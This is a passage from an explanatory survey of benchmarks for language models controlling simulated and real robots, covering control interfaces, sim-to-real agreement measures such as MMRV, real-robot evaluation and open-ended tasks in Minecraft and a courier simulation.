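To find the cause, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one skill at a time. A correct written description of every visible object made little difference. In interaction tasks, a ready-made list of subtasks and the ability to teleport to visible objects each helped considerably. In search tasks, a command that turned the camera to face the target helped most. The skill that limits success can therefore differ between tasks, even when the controls are the same.

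NativeEmbodied also reports results for two models asked to think before each action. Their planning and perception scores rose, but they succeeded less often at walking to an object and aiming the camera. A change that improves a model's plans can therefore make its movements worse. This doesn't always happen, since longer reasoning greatly helped the LIBERO-trained model described earlier. All 15 models in the benchmark date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are better evidence of differences between levels than of what models can do now.

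EmbodiedBench (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar gap. Its EB-ALFRED part takes chores from ALFRED and lets the model choose commands such as "find a mug" and "pick up the mug". Its manipulation part asks the model to write numbers for the position, angle and opening of a robot's gripper. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of EB-ALFRED and 28.9% of the manipulation tasks, the best manipulation score in the original results. But the manipulation tasks are tabletop jobs rather than the same household chores, so the gap reflects a change of task as well as a change of control. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models are far better at controlling robot arms.

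### One model with different controls

The effect of the controls is easier to isolate when the model and the tasks stay the same. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports such a comparison on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of precise two-armed work. In some versions, GPT-6 Astra worked with π0.5, which the researchers had trained on RoboDojo. On its own, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time.

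| What GPT-6 Astra does | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Sets target positions for the gripper | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Gives a direction and distance for each movement | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| Sets subgoals, which π0.5 carries out without review | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Reviews π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Sets gripper positions, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
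| Reviews proposed movements, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

With the same robot and tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded nearly twice as often when it gave directions and distances instead of joint angles. To use joint angles, the model has to work out how several rotations combine to move the hand, which a standard controller can calculate exactly.

The version that sets subgoals is the closest to a text benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra decides what to do and leaves all the movement to π0.5. This version did no better than π0.5 alone. In the formula above, better planning adds almost nothing when the probability of carrying out a plan is close to zero. GPT-6 Astra raised the score only when it could also change the movements.

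#### From joint torques to a trained walking policy

Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's researchers tested a wider range of controls in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). They had language models set motor forces directly, write a control program in Python, train a policy by trial and error, or instruct a policy that someone else had trained. They conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot and its controls as on the model.

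When the models controlled a robot arm directly on LIBERO tasks, the best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. The researchers then gave it a cursor that it could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at a given point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Depth maps and coloured object outlines, which contain much of the same information, made little difference. Apparently the form of the information matters as well as its content, and a measured distance is easier to turn into a movement than a coloured image.

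The models could also supervise MolmoAct, a VLA that proposes each movement, by accepting, changing or replacing its proposals. All of them did far better than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone, because they sometimes overruled good proposals. Claude Mythos Preview did this more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and scored below them. Its readiness to overrule the VLA helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, where Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed at a significant rate.

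More abstract controls don't always make a task easier. In one navigation test, models received an overhead map of an L-shaped corridor and had to send all of a four-legged robot's walking commands in advance. They didn't need to interpret camera images, but they couldn't correct a bad turn during the run. Most models struggled at first and improved after practice runs on the same course. On a longer course, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Claude Mythos Preview succeeded even after 20 practice runs.

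#### What counts as driving a humanoid?

Humanoids show how much a single phrase can cover. None of the models that Berman and colleagues tested ever got a collapsed humanoid back on its feet, whether by setting motor forces, by writing a program or by training a policy of their own. On SIMPLE, another simulated humanoid benchmark, existing controllers handle walking and balance while GPT-6 Astra tells them where to move the body and arms. It completed 70.8% of four tasks without demonstrations and 90.8% after studying them, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

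In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", in which GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten simulated tasks. The earlier failures to stand up involved different models and tasks, so comparing them with this result doesn't measure progress at a single level of control. Anyone who claims that a model can drive a humanoid needs to specify whether the model also has to keep the robot upright.

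### A language model that outscored a motor policy

Berman and colleagues found that the trained policy MolmoAct, working alone, did better on LIBERO's standard tasks than any general-purpose model they tested. Larchenko and colleagues got the opposite result in their 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge entry. On 14 household tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average q-score of 0.639, while their learned policy averaged 0.108. On a task that involved installing smoke detectors, GPT-6 Astra scored 1.0 and the policy scored 0.10.

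#### The tools

GPT-6 Astra did not send 30 motor commands a second. It wrote short programs that used three tools:

- *observe* returns the camera images and the state of the robot.
- *xyz* gives the position in space of every pixel, calculated from the depth images.
- *act* sends one goal, such as a position for the gripper or a movement of the base. A controller then works out a motor command for each simulator step until the robot reaches the goal, gets stuck or runs out of steps.

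These tools follow the competition's rules, since they use only the cameras, depth readings and robot state that every entrant receives. But they let GPT-6 Astra take the same test at a higher level of abstraction than the learned policy. The policy had to produce every motor command, while GPT-6 Astra chose positions and left the joint movements to a controller, as in the RoboDojo version with gripper targets.

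The tools can fail, unlike the typed commands in ALFWorld. The *act* tool can report that a movement got stuck. No tool reports whether the gripper is touching an object, so GPT-6 Astra has to judge from the images and finger positions whether its grip is firm. It still had difficulty with pouring and precise placement, and it sometimes knocked objects out of place.

#### The practice

Before the test, GPT-6 Astra practised each task in a training version of the scene. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check which goal conditions held, and restore the scene to try again. If it kept failing, it compared its movements with human demonstrations. When a step worked, it wrote down the commands and measurements. Every test episode then began with a copy of the whole practice conversation and these notes, but the model could no longer save or restore the scene or check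 the goal conditions.

GPT-6 Astra could apply some of what it had learned to new layouts. During the last two days of practice, the team moved it to training scenes it had not seen, and it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts. This is better evidence of skill than success at repeating a task in the same scene, although the tasks were still familiar.

#### How the team chose the tasks

GPT-6 Astra practised 27 tasks, and the team used it on 14 of them. The learned policy was weak on all 14, and either GPT-6 Astra had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero, so using GPT-6 Astra could hardly lower the score. This was a sensible way to raise the team's score, but it exaggerates the difference between the two systems. The policy's average on these tasks was bound to be low because they were chosen for its weakness, whereas it scored 0.392 over all 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra has no comparable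 score over all 100 tasks, or even over the 27 it practised.

The policy was also not the strongest available. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another entry whose learned policies scored 0.604 across the 100 public tasks and might have scored much higher than 0.108 on the same 14. A general-purpose model has less to add when the policy is already good. Adding one to diagnose failures and guide corrections raised that entry's score only to 0.641.

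The public results for Larchenko's team include only 106 of the 140 episodes that GPT-6 Astra was meant to play, because time ran out. If all 140 had counted, the team's overall score would have been about

0.392 + 14 × (0.639 − 0.108) / 100 = 0.466

The published score was 0.446, so the missing episodes have little effect on the overall result. What the comparison means depends much more on the choice of tasks.

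#### Did the tools or the model earn the score?

Larchenko and colleagues found that changes to the tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. An early version of the system estimated positions from pixels and missed grasps by centimetres. When it calculated positions from depth instead, the worst error was about a thousandth of a millimetre. Another early version sent several movements at once, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell afterwards what had happened. The robot also fell over during long movements until the team limited its speed.

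How the team used the model also mattered. They first left the learned policy in control and called GPT-6 Astra only for short rescues, but found no gain they could attribute to the rescues. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, the combined system scored zero in all eight trials, as the policy did alone. After each rescue, control returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

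Larchenko and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra without the tools or without practice, and they didn't give the same tools and practice to a weaker model. The score of 0.639 therefore reflects the model, tools and practice together. The RoboDojo results also suggest that preparation and help with movement both contribute a lot. Success rose from 15.6% to 29.7% with notes from demonstrations, and to 54.2% when GPT-6 Astra could also review a trained policy's movements. Testing several models with identical tools would show how much of the performance depends on the model.

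The combination is also slow and expensive. A typical episode took about 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars in model fees, while the learned policy costs about 30 cents per episode to run and simulate. The simulation pauses while GPT-6 Astra generates its output, so the score doesn't show whether the model could act in time in a real kitchen.

### Which inferences between levels are valid?

A plan that fails in text, like the one that leaves the fridge closed, will usually fail on a robot too, but a plan that succeeds in text may not work on a robot. A text failure can also come from the abstraction itself, as when ALFWorld rejects a command because "coffeetable" is spelled as two words. A text failure is therefore evidence about a robot only if the plan would also be wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

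An agent that can look again after each movement may complete more tasks than its planning score suggests. In *LADDER*, GPT-6 Astra often misjudged from still images which subgoals were complete, but it finished most of the tasks when it controlled the arm.

Some abilities do predict motor performance across levels. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with questions about images and videos of robots at work. It also turned several open models into motor policies with a little extra training and compared the two sets of scores. Recognising objects and their properties correlated strongly with success on CALVIN (r = 0.88), as did understanding the scene (r = 0.83). Choosing the right places to touch and paths to follow correlated with success on LIBERO's Long suite (r = 0.68). These results support using such questions to choose a model for further training,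 but they come from only a few models, and a generally better model could do well on both tests without one skill causing the other.

Luo and colleagues didn't include planning scores in that comparison, and another of their results gives a reason to doubt that planning scores would predict as well. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9 out of 100 for its long plans when it could see the scene and 73.7 when it couldn't. People scored 54.5. If a model can write an equally good plan without seeing the room, its score mostly reflects knowledge of how such tasks usually go. But the image raised the score from 38.5 to 50.8 when the request was indirect, such as "I'm thirsty", and raised the average on perception questions from 27.1 to 56.2.

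Performance on movement tasks is also an unreliable guide to planning ability. The 2025 BEHAVIOR winner completed long activities without reading an instruction, so its success showed that it could carry out trained routines, but not that it could plan a new one. Claude Mythos Preview's 6% success rate with a robot arm would have been poor evidence of a planning problem, because a cursor that measured distances raised the rate to 32% without adding anything to the model's plans.

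The safest comparisons change one thing at a time. The RoboDojo test of joint angles and directions kept the model and tasks the same, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the controls. Comparing models on the same tasks with the same controls measures how the models differ, but only for those controls. When Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 supervised the same VLA, which one scored higher depended on whether the VLA had already learned the task.

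## How well do simulated results predict what a real robot does?

For short tabletop tasks, a carefully matched simulator can often predict which of several policies will do best on a real robot. It is much worse at predicting how often each policy will succeed. For whole household activities, there is very little evidence, because long tasks on real robots are slow to run and hard to set up the same way twice.

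### A simulator can be realistic in one way and not in another

A simulator's visuals, physics, tasks and timing can differ in how realistic they are. In BEHAVIOR-1K (Li et al.), 60 people rated images from five simulators for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. OmniGibson averaged 3.20, and none of the others scored above 1.74. But agents in the same paper could pick things up only because the simulator fixed each object to the gripper.

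LIBERO's simulated tabletop looks little like a home, but the arm has to hold the bowl by contact and can drop it. A test on a real arm has real images, physics and timing, but its task, such as putting one carrot on a plate, can still be much simpler than the work people would buy a robot to do.

### How to measure agreement

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with averages R̄ and S̄. The *Pearson correlation* is

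r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The *Pearson correlation*, r, is 1 when the pairs of simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they show no linear pattern. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that r can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. The *Spearman correlation* compares only the two rankings, so swapping two nearly equal policies can lower it as much as swapping a good one with a poor one.

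Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, a paper by a different group, proposed a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account. They used it to test their own simulator, SimplerEnv. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the gap between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes the largest violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

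MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 80%, 50% and 40% of the time on a real robot, and three simulators give the following success rates.

| Simulator | A | B | C | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 35% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 15 points |
| Y | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 17 points |
| Z | 40% | 25% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 28 points |

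Simulator X ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates are 10 points apart. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.067. Simulator Y ranks A and B in the wrong order. They are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is three times as high. Someone who relied on Y would choose B, whose real success rate is 30 points lower than A's.

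Simulator Z scores perfectly on all three measures of agreement but has the largest error. It would help a researcher choose a policy but would badly mislead a buyer who wanted to know how often the robot fails.

MMRV also depends on which policies the researchers test. It can't exceed the gap in real-world performance between the best and worst policies, so any simulator gets a low value when the policies perform about equally well there.

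### SimplerEnv's matched scenes

SimplerEnv takes policies trained on real robots and tests them in simulated versions of two real set-ups, one with a Google robot and one with a smaller arm called WidowX. Li and colleagues wanted the scenes to be realistic enough to rank the policies correctly, but did not try to reproduce real success rates exactly.

The researchers first replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated hand followed the path the real hand had taken. Without this step, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up. They then placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

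The study used about 1,500 episodes. The table shows the agreement for six policies on the Google robot.

| Task | MMRV | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a drinks can | 0.031 | 0.976 |
| Move one object near another | 0.111 | 0.855 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.027 | 0.942 |
| Average | 0.056 | 0.924 |

A common shortcut is to measure how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations that it hasn't trained on. This was a far worse predictor of real-robot performance, with an average MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

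SimplerEnv's simulated results predict real ones well, but its choice of policies made the test easier. Three of the six policies were checkpoints of one model, RT-1, including one from the very beginning of training. It is easier to rank a barely trained policy last than to rank several policies that perform similarly, as current leaderboards have to.

The simulator predicted success rates less well. In a drawer experiment with three policies, the simulated and real rates differed by 13.6 percentage points even after all the visual matching. Changing the objects' weight and friction within plausible limits shifted success rates by up to 15%, though the simulated results still correlated well with the real ones.

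Making only part of the simulated scene look real sometimes made the ranking worse. In the drawer experiment, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when the background and drawer matched the real ones but the arm didn't, and fell to 0.050 when all three matched. The researchers suspect that inconsistent images confuse the policies.

The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. This suggested that changing a real arm's appearance would also hurt the policy's performance. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X. This is strong evidence for the simulator because the prediction came before the real test.

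These results cover rigid objects, fixed cameras and single-step tasks, so they don't show that a simulator can rank policies on cooking, handling cloth or ten-step chores.

### Building scenes from videos

SimplerEnv's scenes took a lot of manual work to build. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated most of it. Its software takes a video of a real robot, estimates the camera's position, builds 3D models of the objects, fills in the background behind them, and uses Gemini to estimate some of the objects' physical properties. This produced about 100 scenes, 70 of them from Bridge, a widely used collection of robot videos.

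People compared pairs of simulated runs from six policies and chose the better run in each pair, for a total of 8,749 comparisons. A vision-language model scored the runs separately, and both methods ranked the policies in the same order. This supports using a model as a judge, but both rankings came from simulated runs, so their agreement doesn't show that the order holds on a real robot.

The real-robot test was much smaller, covering one task and three policies. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA put a carrot on a plate in both the simulator and the real scene, and Octo failed in both. A simulator that picked success or failure by coin flip would match all three real outcomes one time in eight. The test provides too little evidence to establish that RobotArena ∞'s results carry over to real robots, although *LADDER* lists it among simulators whose results do.

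All the policies also scored much higher on SimplerEnv's four Bridge scenes than on the 70 automatic ones. Jangir and colleagues suggest that four selected scenes overstate what policies can do. Alternatively, errors in the automatic scenes may make them harder than the originals. Only tests on real robots in a good sample of the 70 scenes could distinguish between the two explanations.

### From a simulated apartment to a real one

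For household activities, the most direct evidence comes from a small trial in the BEHAVIOR-1K paper. Li and colleagues scanned a mock apartment and turned it into an interactive simulated scene. They ran the rubbish-collection task from their simulated tests with Tiago, a wheeled, two-armed robot. The policy again only had to choose among ready-made skills.

| Condition | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
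| Simulation, trained policy | 50 | about 40% |
| Real apartment, person chooses the skills | 27 | about 22% |
| Real apartment, trained policy | 26 | 0% |

The first and last rows are for the same policy, whose success rate fell from about 40% to zero. In the middle row, a person made every decision and the robot still usually failed, so better planning alone would not have closed the gap.

Grasping caused around 40% of the real failures under both conditions but none in simulation, where the grip was automatic. For the trained policy, another 44% of errors came from choosing the wrong skill because the real images differed from the simulated ones. The real camera handled bright and dark areas poorly, and the wood grain on the tables was different. OmniGibson's images looked realistic to people, but the policy was sensitive to differences people might hardly notice.

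The real robot also stopped in slightly wrong places and then couldn't reach the object. In the simulation, it had always been given its exact position.

With 26 runs and no successes, the true success rate could still be around 10%. The trial also used only one activity and one trained policy, so it can't show whether OmniGibson ranks policies correctly. The trial is much better evidence about which simplifications cause problems.

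### LADDER's real-robot comparison

On real WidowX and Franka arms, *LADDER* tested three of its ten systems: the policy alone, the planner with checks, and PSP-Agent, which uses ready-made movements. The tests used 12 episodes per task and no more than five subgoals. The simulated column below combines the two- and three-subgoal tasks from *LADDER*'s largest WidowX suite. The other columns cover all the multi-subgoal tasks that the three systems shared on each real arm.

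| System | Simulated WidowX, 2–3 subgoals | Real WidowX, 2–3 subgoals | Real Franka, 2–5 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 16% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Planner with checks | 54% | 31.0% | 58.3% |
| PSP-Agent | 65% | 76.2% | 75.0% |

The systems rank in the same order in simulated and real tests every time, but their success rates differ. On the WidowX, the simulation overestimated the success rates of both systems that use the learned policy and underestimated PSP-Agent's. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since the simulated set includes kinds of tasks that the real set lacks. No single correction, such as subtracting 20 points, would turn the simulated rates into the real ones.

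On the simplest tasks, too, the three systems performed differently on the real arm but not in simulation. Each completed 89.6% of the one-subgoal episodes in that simulated suite. On the real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts, the planner with checks in 18, and PSP-Agent in all 24.

The WidowX ranking is convincing because each system was tested on 84 multi-subgoal episodes and the gaps are large. On the Franka, PSP-Agent succeeded in 27 of 36 episodes and the planner with checks succeeded in 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

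The evidence is weakest for the longest task, which has five subgoals. PSP-Agent succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts, and the other two systems in 0 and 1. But PSP-Agent was allowed 1,700 steps and the others only 950, and all three of its successes took more than 1,200. The researchers ran PSP-Agent twice on this task and left out the first run, which had no successes. They recorded no reason for the repeat. Counting the first run instead of the second would lower PSP-Agent's Franka total to 24 of 36, still the highest of the three.

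In simulation, PSP-Agent received the true distance to every point. On the real arms it had to estimate distances from camera images, and it still did well. GPT-Policy, the best system in simulation, wasn't tested on a real arm, so its lead over PSP-Agent has only been shown in simulation.

### Testing on real robots directly

Researchers can avoid having to match a simulator to reality by testing only on real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that own the same kind of Franka arm. In each session, a server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction of their choice, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. The test is double-blind, so the evaluator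 doesn't know which policies are running.

A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its simplest form, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy i has an ability θᵢ, and the chance that evaluators prefer i to j is

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A policy with three times the ability of another should win 75% of comparisons between them. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, because comparing policies on a very easy or very hard task shows little about which is better.

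Researchers collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 episodes in total. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this full ranking than one from the usual method, which runs the same number of episodes at a single site.

RoboArena evaluators match the scene for the two policies in a pair, but can change everything before the next pair. This makes RoboArena more varied than a fixed test but harder to repeat. Researchers can't easily test a new policy in an earlier scene, or change only the lighting to measure its effect. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also raises the difficulty of changing one factor at a time, and adds that RoboArena uses only one type of robot. A preference ranking also doesn't give a success rate, since the better of two policies may still fail.

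Other projects keep the tasks fixed. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a large real-robot evaluation from the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face. It hosts the tests through a set called Table30, according to He and colleagues. The real-robot half of *RoboDojo* (2026) has 18 tasks on three kinds of robot, with a standard procedure for resetting each scene. Each policy gets ten attempts per task, or 180 trials in total. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is still about 7 percentage points either way. By comparison, each team in the RoboEval rerun had 8,000 simulated episodes.

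Much of the effort in testing a real robot goes into resetting the scene by hand. Jangir and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers aligned a T-shaped block with 20 set starting positions for each policy they compared.

Household activities would be far more work to test on a real robot. If a robot attempted each of the 100 BEHAVIOR Challenge tasks ten times at the speed of the human demonstrations, the attempts alone would take about 98 hours. After each attempt, somebody would have to put the house back in order and replace any food the robot had cooked. This helps explain why real tests mostly use short tasks, even though simulated results most need checking on long ones.

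### When the simulation waits for the model

Like the BEHAVIOR Challenge, *LADDER* pauses its simulation while a system computes, and its time limits count only simulated time. In the BEHAVIOR entry from Larchenko and colleagues, the median episode controlled by GPT-6 Astra ran about 17 times slower than real time, so two minutes in the simulated home took more than half an hour. The simulator itself often runs slower than real time, so a real robot might wait somewhat less.

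Learned policies are much faster. The policy in the same entry takes 116 milliseconds to predict a second of motion, so it could probably keep up with a real robot. He et al. report that their system averaged just over two simulator steps a second in the official test, compared with 30 in real time. But it was serving up to 100 episodes at once on limited hardware, so that figure doesn't measure how fast it would be with one robot.

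Pausing the simulator while the model computes weakens any claim that a slow system is ready for a home. It also weakens claims about tasks in which the world keeps changing, such as pouring a drink, frying an egg or catching a slipping cup, because the model gets as long as it needs to respond. LIBERO-MOR's test of delayed commands showed that slow responses can hurt performance on short tasks too. A score from a paused simulation also can't show that a slow system is more useful than a fast one, because it leaves out the delay.

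Pausing the simulation matters much less for claims about choosing the right object, putting steps in a workable order or finding a reachable grasp, as long as nothing would move while the robot waits. PSP-Agent also has to wait for a vision-language model between movements, and it completed about three quarters of its multi-subgoal episodes on real arms, where time could not be paused.

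## Do any of these benchmarks test open-ended decisions?

Most of these benchmarks don't test open-ended decisions. In nearly all of them, the designers have decided what counts as finished, and the agent only has to work out how to get there. Minecraft and a simulated delivery job come closer, because an agent there may have to choose its own tasks, weigh priorities or cope with a changing world. But most scores still don't account for broken objects or give credit for asking what a person meant.

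Researchers use "open-ended" loosely. It covers at least five features, and a task can have some without the others:

- The goal is vague, or the agent chooses it.
- Many different results would be acceptable.
- Priorities compete, so doing better on one can mean doing worse on another.
- The world changes while the agent is busy or thinking.
- The task has no fixed end point, so the agent has to decide what to do next and when to stop.

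Looking after a home has all five. The table shows how far each kind of benchmark goes.

| Kind of benchmark | Vague or self-chosen goal | Many acceptable results | Competing priorities | World changes by itself | No fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation suites | No | Small differences in position | No | Hardly | No |
| Instruction following (ALFRED) | No | Any counter or cabinet of the right type | No | No | No |
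| Text and program | Rarely | Often, if a validator checks the plan | No | No | No |
| Long-horizon household | Partly, in LongAct's concise requests | Yes, within a fixed list of conditions | Mainly time, and the order of dishes in CookBench | Food heats up | No |

Many of these benchmarks accept more than one result, but usually only because the same conditions can be met in different ways. Even LongAct's free-form requests come with a fixed checklist of final object states. An agent in ALFRED or LongAct decides when to stop, but the right moment is as soon as all the conditions hold.

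### Getting the kitchen ready for guests

Fixed goal conditions make scoring exact and repeatable, but somebody has to write them before the episode starts, which is hard when the right result depends on what the agent finds.

Suppose the request is "get the kitchen ready for guests", and six people are coming. A designer might write this checklist:

1. The plates from lunch are in the dishwasher.
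2. The counter is empty.
3. The table is clean.
4. Six glasses are on the table.
5. The fridge is closed.

One robot washes the plates by hand, wipes the table, and sets out plates, glasses and snacks along the counter so that guests can serve themselves. Most hosts would be pleased with this result, but it meets only the third and fifth conditions, so the robot scores 0.4 and fails the task.

Another robot throws away a birthday cake to clear the counter, then does everything else on the list. All five conditions hold, so it scores 1.

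The designer could fix both problems by allowing glasses on the counter and requiring the cake to survive. But another kitchen might need different conditions, such as for a cat sleeping on a chair or a note from the host on the fridge. Adding alternatives is fairly easy, since BEHAVIOR's goal language already allows "either cabinet". It is much harder to list everything that should stay as it was, because some things in the kitchen ought to change.

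BEHAVIOR-1K has two activities close to this one. In three rounds of ten episodes, He and colleagues averaged a q-score of 0.40 for setting up a coffee station and fully completed the task once. For setting up a bar for a cocktail party, they averaged 0.82 and fully completed the task nine times. These scores measure how reliably the robot put the required objects in the required places, not whether it could decide what a party needs.

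### Minecraft as an open world

Minecraft is a game in which players dig up blocks, make tools and build whatever they like. It has no required goal or storyline, so it has become the main alternative to household tests.

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) divided Minecraft tasks by whether a program could score them. The 1,581 *programmatic* tasks, such as surviving for a set number of days or making a gold pickaxe, each have a success function. The 1,560 *creative* tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have none. The researchers wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3.

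The creative tasks accept a huge range of results, but the agent is still given each goal. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent choose its own goals. The system prompts GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible. Given a text description of the agent's inventory and surroundings, GPT-4 proposes a suitable next task and writes a program for it. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error and tries again, moving on after four failed rounds. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done, and the system saves successful programs for later use.

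Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs, which the comparison agents never did. This is good evidence that an agent can keep setting itself achievable tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether the tasks were worth doing, because the researchers measured items, tools and distance travelled. An agent would score higher on the item count by picking one of every flower than by spending the same time building a good house.

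#### Ready-made commands and public guides

Voyager controlled its player through Mineflayer, a programming library, rather than playing from the screen. Its programs could call functions such as "mine block" and "craft item". Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to solve vision or motor control.

GPT-4 had also learned about Minecraft from the internet, and Wang and colleagues deliberately relied on that knowledge to suggest tasks. The game is unusually well documented. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 videos and 6,735 wiki pages, which included the recipes for crafted objects. GPT-4's recall wasn't perfect, and it once tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist, before switching to a wooden axe after the error message. But any beginner's guide gives the usual order of progress, from wood to stone to iron to diamond, while no such guide exists for a stranger's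 kitchen.

In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage. They had Claude Opus 4.6 discard tasks that depend on the game's peculiar rules, leaving 1,497 of 3,382. They then combined these into 813 test scenes of one to four steps each. The instructions leave out some necessary steps, such as making the tool needed to mine a block, so the agent has to work them out. Programs check each step, for example by looking for an item in the inventory.

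| Model | One-step tasks | Tasks with two to four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 7.6% |

If each step succeeded independently 77.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 would finish 36% of four-step tasks, so its 23.9% is low even for the longest tasks. A plausible reason is that the model must also find the hidden steps. The ranking is less certain because Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the scenes, and people approved them by watching its attempts. The filter also doesn't measure how much game knowledge normally helps, so researchers would have to compare the same models on the discarded tasks to find out.

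#### Playing from the screen in real time

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) measured the effect of ready-made commands much more directly. The benchmark has eight stages of the survival game, a ten-hour run from starting with nothing to defeating a dragon, and 70 player-made maps, including mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses. The standard test uses 20 of the maps. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so zombies can attack between commands.

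Each agent played through three interfaces. With the *screen*, it saw screenshots and sent key presses and mouse movements. *Basic tools* gave it facts in text, a remembered map, and commands such as moving or mining a block. *Macro tools* added routines that find routes, gather materials, make whatever a recipe requires and fight the dragon, and also revealed hidden objects. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest system.

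| Interface | Survival stages | Player-made maps | Ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 30.3 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| Basic tools | 51.2 | 28.4 | 48.7 |
| Macro tools | 98.9 | 39.6 | 89.5 |

With macro tools, the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5 on the survival stages, so most of that success comes from the routines. The same Claude model scored only 30.3 from the screen, so knowing how to win is clearly not enough. The macro tools added much less on the player-made maps, where survival routines are of little use.

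None of the four systems fully completed any of the 29 standard tasks when playing from the screen in real time. Pausing the game while the model thinks raised Claude's stage score from 30.3 to 38.4 when it played from the screen, and from 51.2 to 81.0 when it had basic tools. Extra time apparently helps an agent much more when it already knows what is around it and can act reliably. Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so small differences mean little.

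LiveCraft also shows that deciding when to stop can matter as much as skill. When GPT-6 Astra played from the screen, it ended all 16 of its survival-stage runs itself with most of the time unused, and reported that it had not completed the goal. In the ten-hour run, it kept playing and got about as far as the other systems.

LiveCraft has a changing world and many possible routes, but its designers chose every goal, so it tests whether an agent can pursue a long-horizon goal under pressure. Voyager is a better example of an agent choosing what to do.

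### A courier's working day

*DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests competing priorities more directly than any of the Minecraft benchmarks. The agent works as a food courier in a simulated city for two virtual hours, starting with $100, full stamina and an electric scooter at half charge. It chooses which orders to accept, when to rest or recharge, and whether to buy equipment or rent a car. Meanwhile, food cools, ice cream melts and late deliveries earn less.

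The agent sees maps and a street view. It can take single steps, but it can also name a destination and let the simulator handle the route. Its score is hourly profit:

P = E_base + E_rating − C

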